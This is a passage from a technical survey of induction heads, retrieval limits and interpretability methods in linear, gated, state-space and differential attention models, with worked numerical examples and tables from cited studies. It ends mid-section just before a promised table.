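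The counting limit holds but is loose. A linear head with 128-entry keys and values stores 16,384 numbers, or 262,144 bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is enough for about 16,800 random tokens in one head, and a model has many heads. The limit therefore can't explain why recurrent models fail to retrieve a single sentence from a text of 16,000 tokens. More likely reasons are interference between keys and the inability of linear heads to sharpen their attention by scaling up their queries. The model also has to select what to store before it processes the question.

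In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues compared attention with gated convolutions, an older softmax-free design, and found that recall of earlier phrases accounted for 82% of the difference in language-modelling perplexity. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled more than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion. In a 2024 follow-up, they introduced Based, which combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens. Recall improved with memory size, so designers could trade accuracy against speed.

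These studies established the problem in models that newer designs have since replaced. Gated convolutions have no forget gates that respond to the text, and the first Mamba had a much smaller memory than Mamba-2. The comparison with FoX is more relevant to current models because Lin, He and colleagues trained every model on the same data and tuned the learning rate for each. It shows that the retrieval gap still existed in 2025, at least for models of 760 million parameters.

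### Recent attempts to improve recall without softmax

A forget gate tells a linear head roughly how old a token is, but it cannot single out a token at a particular distance. Movahedi and colleagues addressed this with Selective RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles computed from the text. If φ is the total angle between positions j and i, and R(φ) is the corresponding rotation, the implicit attention weight becomes

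wᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ (qᵢ · R(φ) kⱼ)

With rotation, a query can match a key best at one particular angle, and therefore at one distance or after one kind of text. Movahedi and colleagues report that adding rotation to gated linear models improves both copying and retrieval. Rotation can improve how a head uses its state, but it doesn't increase how much the state can hold.

Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, tried subtraction instead. Each layer runs two Mamba blocks on the same input, normalises both outputs and subtracts λ times the second from the first. Each block is half the usual width, which keeps the total size about the same. Unlike in differential attention, the two blocks compute separate values, so subtraction cancels an irrelevant token's contribution only if the blocks have learned to represent it similarly.

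One retrieval experiment compared a pretrained Mamba model with 370 million parameters to a version with differential layers in place of the last 12 of its 48 layers. Both models were trained further on 2 billion tokens from books, then tested on five tasks from BABILong, which require simple reasoning about facts hidden in long passages. The differential model did better on long contexts, with up to 3.5 times the accuracy of the original. After both models were also trained on the tasks, using texts of up to 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was at most 2.11 times the original's.

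A ratio can make a small improvement look large, since a factor of 3.5 could mean 70% against 20% or 7% against 2%. The conversion put the differential model at a disadvantage, because its new layers started from weights trained for a different design. The results suggest that subtraction can help retrieval without softmax, but they are not a replication of the needle results for differential attention.

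Their other long-context result is much less convincing. Schneider and colleagues trained two 370-million-parameter models from scratch, a Mamba model and one that alternates ordinary and differential layers, and measured their loss on LongCrawl64, the dataset that Lin, He and colleagues had used. The differential model's loss stayed near 9.98 as the context grew, while Mamba's rose. But if these losses are in nats, 9.98 is close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. The standard 360-million-parameter transformer in the FoX experiments had a loss of about 2.0 on this dataset.

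A mismatch between tokenizers, the programs that turn text into numbered tokens, might be responsible. LongCrawl64 stores its text as token numbers from GPT-2's tokenizer, but Schneider and colleagues trained their models with GPT-NeoX's tokenizer. If they didn't convert the numbers, both models received near-random text, and a flat loss would not be evidence about how the models use long contexts.

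Hybrid models avoid the problem by keeping some softmax layers. Zeng and colleagues found that softmax layers do the lookup in Qwen3.5, and the same may be true of other hybrids such as Qwen3-Next. A high needle-in-a-haystack score in such a model therefore can't show whether its linear heads could retrieve the answer on their own.

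## Whether induction circuits form in the same way

Two models can copy equally well using different mechanisms. A standard transformer typically uses a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head. Several newer designs also contain token shift or short convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions. Either could replace the previous-token head, so a model might have induction heads without any previous-token heads.

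### Putting the previous token into the key

The Pro version of FoX computes an ordinary key, k̃ᵢ = W_K xᵢ, and then blends it with the key before it:

kᵢ = norm(mᵢ k̃ᵢ₋₁ + (1 − mᵢ) k̃ᵢ)

Each head computes the mixing weight mᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, from the hidden state at position i. The norm function rescales the result to a standard size. The head blends the values similarly, using a separate mixing weight.

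In the same sequence, BOS, A, B, C, A, suppose the final A's query gives a logit of 3 with A's own unshifted key and 0 with every other key, ignoring the rescaling and the forget gates. Without the shift, the head attends mostly to the two copies of A. If m is 1 everywhere, the key at B is A's key, so B has a logit of 3, every other position has 0, and B gets 83% of the attention. If the OV circuit copies what it reads, this single layer completes "A B … A" with "B". At m = 0.5, B and both copies of A have logits of 1.5, and B gets only 29%.

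The head must shift its keys but not its values. If it also replaced B's value with A's, it would attend to B and copy A.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, studied a simpler version. They give each set of keys and values four learned numbers, which are the same at every token:

k̂ᵢ = α₁ kᵢ + α₂ kᵢ₋₁

v̂ᵢ = β₁ vᵢ + β₂ vᵢ₋₁

Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with a single head of this type can represent an idealised induction head exactly. The comparable construction for a standard transformer takes two layers, uses vectors twice as wide and only approximates the same function. Its first layer uses an ALiBi penalty to pick out the previous token, but other tokens always receive a little attention. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this compares two constructions, so it doesn't prove that a standard transformer needs the extra width.

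Training experiments gave the same ranking. On random sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before, a one-layer standard transformer with about 20 million parameters struggled to learn the rule. A one-layer model with KV shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than a two-layer standard model with twice the parameters. KV shifting gave no advantage when the models had to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences, so it seems to help specifically with induction rather than with learning token sequences in general.

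### What a language model does with the shift

Xu and colleagues also trained language models with and without KV shifting. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, KV shifting raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it raised the average from 38.1 to 38.8. The training data is private, and they ran most experiments only once. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, they trained five pairs of models with different random seeds, and the model with KV shifting had the lower loss in every pair.

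The learned numbers give some idea of how many heads could use one-layer induction. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of keys and values, each serving several query heads. They sorted these sets by whether the current or the previous token had the larger weight:

| | Larger key weight on the current token | Larger key weight on the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Larger value weight on the current token | 50 | 17 |
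| Larger value weight on the previous token | 9 | 52 |

One-layer induction requires pairing the previous token's key with the current token's value, and only 17 of the 128 sets have this arrangement. The weights start at random, so about 32 sets would be expected to start with it, and training roughly halved that number. This would make sense if a model needs only a few induction heads. But the count doesn't reflect how far apart the two weights are, and nobody has checked whether the heads using those 17 sets attend to the successor of a repeated token.

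One of the 17, in the seventeenth layer, has key weights of 0.08 (current) and 0.43 (previous), and value weights of 0.34 (current) and −0.15 (previous). A head that used it for induction would copy B and subtract some of A's value. Attention weights in this model are all positive, so the subtraction comes from the shift.

### Both steps inside one layer

To find out which route a trained model takes, researchers have to change its internal state. Aryaman Arora (not the Arora of *Zoology*), Rathi and colleagues did this for seven architectures in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025). They trained small models on associative recall, where the prompt lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give the matching value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. Their lists had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

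They first replaced the relevant key in the list, the first C in the example, with another token, and the model then almost never gave the right answer. Next they restored the original hidden state at one position, just as it entered the second layer. If restoring it at the value, 3, brings back the right answer, the first layer must have recorded the key there, as a previous-token head does. If only restoring it at the final C works, the first layer has already finished the lookup.

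In the largest models they trained, with hidden states of 256 entries, the average probability of the right answer was:

| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

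The transformer and Based use the familiar two-layer circuit, but with different parts. The version of Based in this test alternates short convolutions with linear attention, so a convolution records the key and linear attention looks it up. Mamba and DeltaNet do both steps in the first layer.

Mamba still depends on its short convolution, which normally covers four positions. When Arora and colleagues removed it or cut it to one position, Mamba failed to learn the task. With two positions, performance improved sharply, as one would expect if the model needs the previous token.

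Arora and colleagues then applied the same restoration to the output of the convolution inside each layer. In 9 of the 10 Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the next key in the list. This position is odd, but it works because the convolution covers the earlier key and its value as well. In "A 2 C 3", the convolution at C covers A, 2 and C, so the recurrent part of the layer can store 2 under A there. They therefore conclude that Mamba performs induction, because it associates key and value before it retrieves.

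The table's results come from restoring the hidden state between layers, which can show whether the two steps of induction fall in different layers but not whether there are two steps. A transformer with KV shifting that completed induction in its first layer would give the same result as Mamba. The test inside the layer covered only Mamba, so DeltaNet's high score at the final key doesn't show how it associates the pairs.

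How a model does the lookup depends on the task as well as the architecture. Arora and colleagues built a second test, Associative Treecall, using strings with nested phrases, where a key and its value can be several tokens apart. Softmax attention and Based again recorded the key at the value, while the standard Mamba did the lookup in one layer. But this time Mamba could also learn without its convolution, reaching 93.4%, slightly more than Based's 92.2%. In that version, restoring the hidden state at the value brought back most of the performance, and Mamba had formed a two-layer circuit like a transformer's. Some pairs are more likely than others in these strings, so part of each score comes from guessing the likely pairs.

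Other kinds of matching might show a larger difference. In the match-and-copy task of Gonon and colleagues, the query is only correlated with its match. State-space models (the family that includes Mamba) and other models without attention did much worse on this task than transformers with similar training and inference budgets. The transformer's circuit was also reusable, since a model trained on the task's random vectors quickly learned to classify handwritten characters when its attention layers were frozen and new input and output embeddings were trained.

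### Matching on more than one token

An ordinary induction head matches a single token, but predicting real text often requires more context. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with strings generated by random finite automata, simple machines whose current state determines which symbols can come next. Each prompt contained strings from an automaton absent from the training data, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples.

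Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models. Their predictions closely resembled those of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens earlier in the sequence. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to n-gram heads, which extend induction heads to matches on several tokens. The transformers' hidden states also encoded these counts better than the other models' hidden states did.

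Token shift alone cannot produce such a head in a single layer. Suppose the text is "X A B … X A". For a head to match on both X and A, the key at B and the query at the second A must each contain both tokens. FoX shifts keys and values but not queries, so the query contains X only if an earlier layer put it there. KV shifting has the same limit, which could explain why Xu and colleagues gained nothing from extending the shift to two or three earlier tokens. Mamba's convolution comes before the recurrent block, so it affects the vectors that act as both queries and keys. The convolution spans four positions, so one layer could in principle match on three tokens and retrieve the fourth.

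Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads into several architectures. In language models with 340 million parameters, this lowered perplexity by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%. Every type of model they tested improved, including transformers, which can learn these heads without help but apparently don't learn all the ones they could use.

### A few heads that gather and aggregate

Large pretrained models have more layers than these test models and are given harder problems. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) examined how such models answer MMLU questions, where the model has to give the letter of the correct option. They found a two-step process in both transformers and state-space models. A gather head collects the content of each option at that option's last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end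 of the prompt attends most to the last token of the correct option.

This resembles an induction circuit, because one head stores context at a position and a later head uses that context to find the position. But a previous-token head copies from one position back, while the gather head has a longer reach because an answer option can be a whole sentence. A shift or a four-position convolution cannot cover that distance in one step.

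Bick and colleagues tested how few heads this needs by cutting Llama 3.1 8B down to its first 18 layers and keeping only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing either of those heads lowered its score to between 24% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while its average on tasks that mainly require knowledge stayed at 39%.

The full model doesn't depend so heavily on a single pair. When it had to look up a word in a list of 20 entries, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Other heads evidently do some of the same work. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much their removal hurt this kind of lookup, then removed the top 20 from several models:

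| Model | MMLU, intact | MMLU, 20 heads removed | Knowledge tasks, intact | Knowledge tasks, 20 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (softmax) | 68.1% | 38.1% | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| Llamba 8B (Mamba-2) | 60.7% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 68.6% |
| Llamba 3B (Mamba-2) | 52.5% | 41.3% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Zamba2 7B (hybrid) | 65.1% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 67.5% |

In Llama, 2% of the heads account for most of the score above chance. Bick and colleagues interpret the small drop in Llamba 8B as redundancy, with many weak heads together doing what a few strong ones do in Llama. This is plausible for MMLU, but less so for other tests and model sizes. Llamba 3B lost 11 points. Removing 30 heads raised Llamba 8B's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 82%, compared with 115% for Llama.

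Llamba is also weak evidence that state-space models arrive at this mechanism independently, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba 7B is better evidence because it had no such teacher. A pruned version reached 52.3% on MMLU with just four channels in the aggregate role. In both models, the implicit attention maps were smoother than in Llama, and the aggregate heads also attended to tokens next to the line breaks. This is consistent with linear heads' difficulty in sharpening their attention.

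A layer-replacement experiment suggests that the aggregate step is the main problem. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba in which each layer had learned separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. For most layers, substituting the original Llama layer had little effect or lowered the score, but substituting layer 17 raised it to 50%. Inserting just one softmax head from that layer raised the score from 33% to 44%.

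Hybrid models seem to develop the same division without being designed to. Zamba2 consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, with two shared attention blocks that it uses repeatedly. Disabling nine attention heads at the last token of the prompt, with every Mamba-2 layer intact, lowered MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Softmax heads therefore do the final lookup, but the intervention was designed not to affect gathering, so it doesn't show which layers gather the information.

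Bick and colleagues see a conflict between their results and those on associative recall, where transformers and most state-space models solved the task differently. They attribute the conflict to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. It looks smaller when we consider Mamba's convolution, since both groups of researchers find that Mamba first associates information and then retrieves it. They differ on whether this happens in one layer or two, which may depend on the distance between the items. A convolution can link a key to the value beside it, but a long answer option needs a mechanism with a longer range.

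In the 2.9-billion-parameter models, KV shifting improved MMLU scores by 4.0 points without examples and by 3.6 points with five. When Xu and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of their letters, the gain was 1.8 points. The shift thus helped more when the model had to look up a letter in the prompt, although this result comes from one pair of training runs.

### Induction heads that double as sinks

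Even when two models use the same circuit, their induction heads can behave differently when there is nothing to copy. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion studied this in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) by training two-layer transformers on short sequences. Each sequence had a BOS token, a run of random tokens, and then a trigger that corresponded to one of the random tokens. The model had to predict the token that had followed that one. At the random positions, there was nothing to copy.

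They call a second-layer head a sink head if it gives BOS more than 90% of its attention at those random positions. They compared six ways of computing attention weights:

| Attention type | How it scores a query and a key | Can weights be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponential of their product | No |
| Sigmoid | Sigmoid of their product | No |
| Elu | A smooth function, kept positive, of their product | No |
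| Elu · elu | Product after making each entry of both positive | No |
| MLP | Product after passing each through a small network | Yes |
| Linear | Plain product | Yes |

Every type except softmax was trained both with and without normalisation, which divides the attention weights by their total. None of the six has an output gate, a forget gate or a second attention map to subtract.

Sink heads were more common when attention weights were positive and normalised than when they were unnormalised or could be negative. Varre and colleagues only counted models that solved the task more than 95% of the time, so models without sinks could still perform induction. They also note that heads in the first layer typically attended to the previous token. The ordinary two-head circuit therefore doesn't seem to require softmax, but induction heads that attend to BOS by default are much more common with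 softmax and similar functions.

The resting-place account could explain these sinks, but Varre and colleagues emphasise the training process. In a simplified model with a classification loss, they prove that training concentrates softmax weights on a single token, even when spreading them out would work just as well. In another version of the experiment, the loss ignored the random positions, and almost no sinks formed with any type of attention. This result fits both explanations, because suppressing a head's output at those positions wouldn't lower the loss, and the positions also supply no gradient to concentrate the attention.

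Adding an output gate to this experiment would help show whether gated induction heads can do without a sink, but the choice of trigger matters. In the main version, the trigger is a special symbol that never appears among the random tokens. A gate could open for those symbols and stay closed otherwise, which is far easier than anything it would have to do in real text. Varre and colleagues also trained models in which the trigger was the repeated token itself. That version would be a better test, because a head in the first layer would have to detect the repetition before a gate could respond to it.

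### What the formulas predict for gated and differential heads

The experiments in this section do not cover softmax attention with output or forget gates, or differential attention. The formulas still allow some predictions about how the two steps would work in these models.

An output gate doesn't change keys, values or attention weights, so the usual induction circuit can form, but its two heads should use their gates differently. A previous-token head has to write at nearly every position, because any token might occur again later, so its gate should stay fairly steady through a text. An induction head has something to write only when the current token matches an earlier one, so its gate should be closed most of the time. A simple check would be to record how much each head's gate varies from token to token in a model like that of Qiu and colleagues. The average gate value would be a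 poor guide, because W_O can make up for a gate that is always low.

In FoX, the prediction depends on token shift. The shifted key in the Pro version makes a previous-token head unnecessary, but a model without the shift still needs one. It is less clear whether the shift also reduces the number of layers needed. The first two layers of the 760-million-parameter model were all local, so an ordinary previous-token head could have operated there before long-range induction could begin. In that model, token shift would reduce the number of heads needed but not the number of layers, except for repetitions close together. Setting the key's mixing weight to 0 in a trained Pro model would show how much its copying relies on the shift.

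Differential attention can also support the standard circuit, because an earlier head can still write the previous token into the keys. The induction head's second map might attend to the earlier copy of A. The head would then raise B's logit and lower A's, much as a KV-shifted head with a negative value weight could.

Qwen3-Next might have induction heads in its softmax layers without any previous-token heads there, because the short convolutions in its gated DeltaNet layers can write information about the previous token into the residual stream. If so, a search limited to the softmax layers would find only the second half of the circuit.

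## Which methods for analysing softmax heads still work

Testing these predictions requires methods that researchers developed for softmax heads, such as reading attention maps, scoring heads for prefix matching and copying, and removing heads. Two other common methods are direct logit attribution and activation patching. Direct logit attribution passes the vector a head writes through the unembedding matrix to find which next-token logits it raises. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Most of these methods still work in the newer designs, but often with a correction:

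| Method | Output gate | Forget gate | Differential attention | Gated linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Multiply by the gate | Unchanged | Use the signed difference | Use the implicit map, then apply normalisation and gate |
| Prefix-matching score | Multiply by the gate | Test several distances | Keep signs, divide by the absolute total | Keep signs, divide by the absolute total |
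| OV copying score | Unchanged for headwise gates, otherwise hold the gate fixed | Unchanged | Combine with the sign of the weight | Hold gate and normalisation fixed |
| Direct logit attribution | Unchanged | Unchanged | Hold V1's normalisation fixed | Hold normalisation fixed |
| Removing a head | Unchanged | Unchanged | Remove both maps together | Unchanged |
| Patching | Patch the gate and the reading together | Hold the forget gates fixed | Hold V1's normalisation fixed | Cutting single links fails in Mamba |
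| Finding induction heads through RoPE | Possible with RoPE | Fails without RoPE | Two values per head | Fails without RoPE |

Most of these answers follow from the formulas. Tests of the methods on trained models come mainly from recurrent architectures such as Mamba.

### Attention maps and effective weights

With an elementwise output gate, a head writes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O diag(gᵢ) W_V xⱼ

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate controls only how strongly each head contributes. The attention map therefore looks the same whether the gate is open or closed, and it can show a clear induction pattern in a head that is almost switched off. In the five-token example, a gate of 0.9 scales the weight of 0.66 on B to 0.59, while a gate of 0.12 scales it to 0.08.

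One fix is to draw the gate into the map. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model with headwise gates, rewrites the gate as an imaginary sink token. If gᵢ = σ(zᵢ) and Zᵢ is the softmax denominator, token j's weight after gating is

gᵢ aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Zᵢ + e^(−zᵢ) Zᵢ)

The extra term in the denominator belongs to a token whose value vector is zero. With a gate of 0.12 in the example, that token has a logit of about 5.4 and takes 88% of the attention, leaving 8% for B and 3% for BOS. This logit changes with every query, unlike the learned sink logit in gpt-oss.

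For the other designs, the effective weight needs more terms. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight after any forget gates or subtraction, and nᵢ for the factor by which a layer normalises the head's output. If |·| is the root mean square of a vector's entries, the effective weight is

eᵢⱼ = nᵢ wᵢⱼ |gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ|

If a layer has no gate or no normalisation, the corresponding factor is 1. In FoX without the Pro additions, the ordinary attention map already includes the forget gates, so the only missing factor is the size of the value.

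In differential attention, wᵢⱼ is the difference between the two maps and keeps its sign. In V1, it also includes the normalisation factor (1 − λ_init) / |rᵢ|. In the example with λ at 0.3, if all values are uncorrelated and of size 1 and the constant 1 − λ_init is left out, normalisation raises B's weight from 0.63 to 1.00 when B matches, and BOS's weight from 0.45 to 0.97 when nothing matches. The head writes just as much when it finds no match, though someone looking only at the difference map would conclude that it writes less.

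In a gated linear head, a row of large weights doesn't mean a large output, because normalisation cancels any change in their overall scale. GLA's output gate follows that step and can still shrink the result, but Mamba-2 reverses the order, as the derivation in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* shows:

H = N G α Z M

From right to left, M is the short convolution, Z its activation function, α the recurrent part, G the gate and N the normalisation of each head. Because N is applied last, a Mamba-2 gate that shrinks all of a head's entries equally has almost no effect, and only differences between the gate's entries affect the output.

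The convolution also mixes the three preceding positions into each position's content, so a weight in α doesn't refer to a single token. In the associative-recall prompt "A 2 C 3", Mamba stores 2 under A when it reaches C, so α would put the weight on C even though the answer came from 2. Multiplying by M traces the weight back to the tokens. In the tests that accompany the derivation, the full maps gave better attributions than maps of the recurrent part alone.

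Effective weights can still be misleading in comparisons between heads, because W_O can compensate for a gate that is always low. The average gate in Qiu and colleagues' model was 0.116, so a gate of 0.12 may be normal for one head and nearly closed for another. Comparing the same head at different tokens avoids this problem. To compare different heads, researchers can measure the size of each head's contribution after W_O.

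Even in standard transformers, attention weights are poor evidence of what a model relies on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the debate that led researchers to this view. In experiments from 2019, very different attention maps produced identical predictions, and removing the most attended tokens often had little effect. Effective weights correct the calculation of a head's output, but they don't show whether later layers use that output.

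### Prefix matching and the distance of the match

A prefix-matching score measures where a head reads, so an output gate doesn't change it. Multiplying each term by the gate turns it into a score for what the head writes. The usual test, which repeats a sequence of random tokens, also makes it easy to see whether the gate responds to matches. There are earlier matches to copy from only in the second half, so a working induction head should have a higher gate there. A low gate on random tokens would not be conclusive, though, since the gate might open only on ordinary text.

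The retrieval score also ignores the gate, and this is harder to fix. Lin and colleagues' criterion considers only a head's most attended token, and a headwise gate can't change which token that is because it multiplies every weight in the row by the same number. The score would have to account for the gate separately, for example by counting a retrieval only when the head's gate is above its own average.

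A FoX head adds a bias Dᵢⱼ to each attention logit, which depends on every forget gate from position j+1 to position i. An analysis of the QK circuit that considers only the query and the key is therefore incomplete. In the five-token example with gates of 0.5, B's logit exceeds BOS's by 2.39, of which 1 comes from content and 1.39 from the forget gates.

The same complication affects tests for composition, in which researchers look for the earlier heads that supply an induction head's query or key. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of language models that fill in masked tokens, splits the attention logit into terms that each pair one component of the query with one of the key. In FoX, these terms would add up to the true logit only if D were included as a separate term.

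The bias also makes the prefix-matching score depend on the length of the test. With 50 random tokens repeated once, the token to copy is always 49 positions back. Take an induction head with constant forget gates of 0.9, a logit of 5 for the match and 0 for everything else:

| Length of the repeated sequence | Distance to the match | Attention on the match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 4 | 0.95 |
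| 25 tokens | 24 | 0.55 |
| 50 tokens | 49 | 0.08 |

The values are for a query in the middle of the second copy. Yin and Steinhardt's version of the test would miss this head, but the 25-token version of Olsson and colleagues would probably detect it. Most heads in the trained FoX model were local, so a single long test could badly undercount its induction heads. Scoring FoX heads at several distances would fix this.

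The score's denominator has to change for differential attention. Yin and Steinhardt divide by the total attention, which is 1 per position for softmax but 1 − λ for differential attention. With λ at 0.8 in the example, B has a weight of 0.59 and the row sums to 0.2, so their formula gives 2.9, when the maximum should be 1. Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights instead gives 0.60. The numerator should keep its sign, so that a head whose second map finds the match gets a negative score. Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights also works for gated linear attention, whose rows can also sum to nearly zero.

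### What the head writes

With an elementwise output gate, a head's OV matrix, W_O diag(gᵢ) W_V, is different at every reading position. If a researcher records the gate along with the attention map and holds both fixed, the output is still linear in the values.

A headwise gate multiplies the matrix by a positive number, so it doesn't change the signs of the eigenvalues or the copying score, which measures a share of the total increase in logits. Elementwise gates can reverse a head's effect on a logit. Suppose a head reads B through two channels, one of which raises B's next-token logit by 3 while the other lowers it by 2. Without a gate, the head raises the logit by 1. With gates of 0.1 and 0.9 on the two channels, it lowers the logit by 1.5. The same head could therefore copy at one token and suppress at another, and a score calculated from W_O W_V would not show this. It is better to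 calculate the score with the gates recorded at many tokens and report how much it varies.

Forget gates don't change the OV circuit, but the Pro version of FoX does, because its token shift mixes each value with the previous one. If token A comes just before token B, a head that attends to B also writes some of A's value, so a copying test has to count both tokens.

Both maps in a differential head share one OV circuit, so the copying score needs no correction. But whether the head raises or lowers a token's logit also depends on the sign of the attention weight. A head with a copying OV circuit suppresses a token when it gives that token a negative weight, as in Kong and colleagues' interpretation of their Mary and John example. A negative weight would raise the logit if the OV circuit were suppressing.

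Gated linear layers need the most care. GLA's output gate can be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of a channel. Mamba applies SiLU to its values after the convolution, which makes them a non-linear function of the hidden states. The unified formulation handles this non-linearity by writing SiLU(x) as σ(x) · x and treating σ(x) as a recorded factor, so the rest is linear.

Direct logit attribution uses the head's output after the gate and W_O, so it needs no change for output gates or forget gates. It does need one for V1 when dividing a head's contribution among the tokens it read, because the tokens' contributions add up correctly only if the normalisation factor is held at its recorded value. In the example with λ at 0.3, B then contributes a vector of size 1.00 and BOS one of size 0.08.

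If B were removed, these numbers would change, because V1 would scale the tiny remaining sum back up to full size. BOS would then account for a vector of size 0.97 instead of 0.08. Attribution with a fixed normalisation describes how the head built its output in one run, but predicting the effect of a change requires recomputing the normalisation. *Induction in Both Directions* avoids a similar problem by converting its models to versions without LayerNorm, the usual normalisation of the hidden state. Removing V1's own normalisation looks less promising, since the model lost its advantage when Ye and colleagues trained it without that step.

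### Removing heads and restoring their inputs

It is easy to remove the wrong thing when ablating a head, even in a standard transformer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was meant to disable single heads in GPT-2 Small. The code set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero. By then W_O has mixed the heads, so the slice contains part of every head's output.

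Huang compared this with the correct procedure, which zeroes the head's slice of the input to W_O. On a copying task with four repeated words, the two procedures' estimates of the 144 heads' effects were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The input to W_O is also the right place to ablate a head in every variant considered here. In a gated model, this means zeroing the head after its gate, which is equivalent to setting the gate to 0. In V1 and GLA, it means ablating the head after its normalisation. Some researchers replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, to avoid giving the model an input unlike any in its training. If they do this before the normalisation, the normalisation scales a small average vector up to full size. In differential attention, the two maps have to be removed together. Deleting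 only the first map of a V1 head leaves the second map with a minus sign, again scaled to full size.

Huang's other checks apply to any architecture. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log probability of the right answer still captures this change. Removing the five top heads one at a time lowered it by an average of 0.41 nats on new examples, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker in a larger test. Four of the five were in the first two layers. Huang does not call them induction heads, because a large effect doesn't show what a head does.

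Other heads can also compensate when one is disabled. When Lin and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads active at each step in Llama 3.1 8B, other heads began to meet the retrieval criterion, including several with high average scores. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled. Gated models may also compensate through their gates, because later gates depend on the hidden state and may open when an earlier head is disabled. Holding the later gates at the values recorded before the head was disabled would show how much of the compensation comes from them.

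Activation patching is harder to interpret with an output gate because the head's output is a product. Suppose a head retrieves a vector of size 1 with a gate of 0.9 in the original run, and a vector of size 0.2 pointing the same way with a gate of 0.1 in a run with a corrupted prompt:

| Restored in the corrupted run | Size of the head's output | Share of the lost output recovered |
|---|---|---|
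| Nothing | 0.02 | 0% |
| What the head retrieved | 0.10 | 9% |
| The gate | 0.18 | 18% |
| Both | 0.90 | 100% |

Patching either part alone makes both look unimportant.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) seem to have encountered this effect in Mamba. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, they patched a 2.8-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. Restoring the gate values alone had very little effect. They then restored the whole hidden state at the last token of the name, but blocked the restored information from reaching the gates. In the first half of the model, blocking the gates greatly reduced the recovery, even more than blocking the convolution and recurrent part did. So the gates were necessary but could not restore the fact alone, as one would expect of one factor in a product.

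Patching the hidden state at one position in FoX also changes that position's forget gate, and with it the weights of all earlier positions. In the five-token example with gates of 0.5, B gets 71% of the attention. If patching the state at C lowers C's gate to 0.01, B's share falls to 6%, although B has not changed. A researcher might conclude that the head reads C. Running the patch again with the forget gates held fixed would separate the gate's effect from the patch's other effects.

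Cutting the link between two positions is a more precise test. Researchers can do this in a softmax head by setting one attention weight to zero, and in a linear head with a scalar forget gate by subtracting wᵢⱼ vⱼ from what the head retrieves. This is more complicated in Gated DeltaNet, because each token both writes its own value and erases part of the earlier state. Researchers can remove the value without undoing the erasure, so they have to decide which effect to test.

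Sharma and colleagues could not cut individual links between tokens in Mamba, because its convolution and activation function mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrent part. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which stops the token's information from reaching any later position. This method was less precise, but the flow of factual information looked similar to that in GPT models.

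### Finding induction heads from weights alone

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a way to find likely induction heads without running the model on any text. It relies on the rotations that RoPE applies to queries and keys. If R(Δ) is the rotation for two tokens Δ positions apart, the attention logit is

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K xⱼ

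up to a constant. Bento separates this into a part that ignores position, W_Qᵀ W_K, and a part that depends on it, P(Δ) = W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K. The measure ρ compares their sizes:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

The average covers distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. A head with a low ρ can hardly respond to position. An induction head should have a low ρ because it looks for matching content wherever that content occurs. Bento tested this on four models by comparing ρ with each head's induction score on repeated random tokens:

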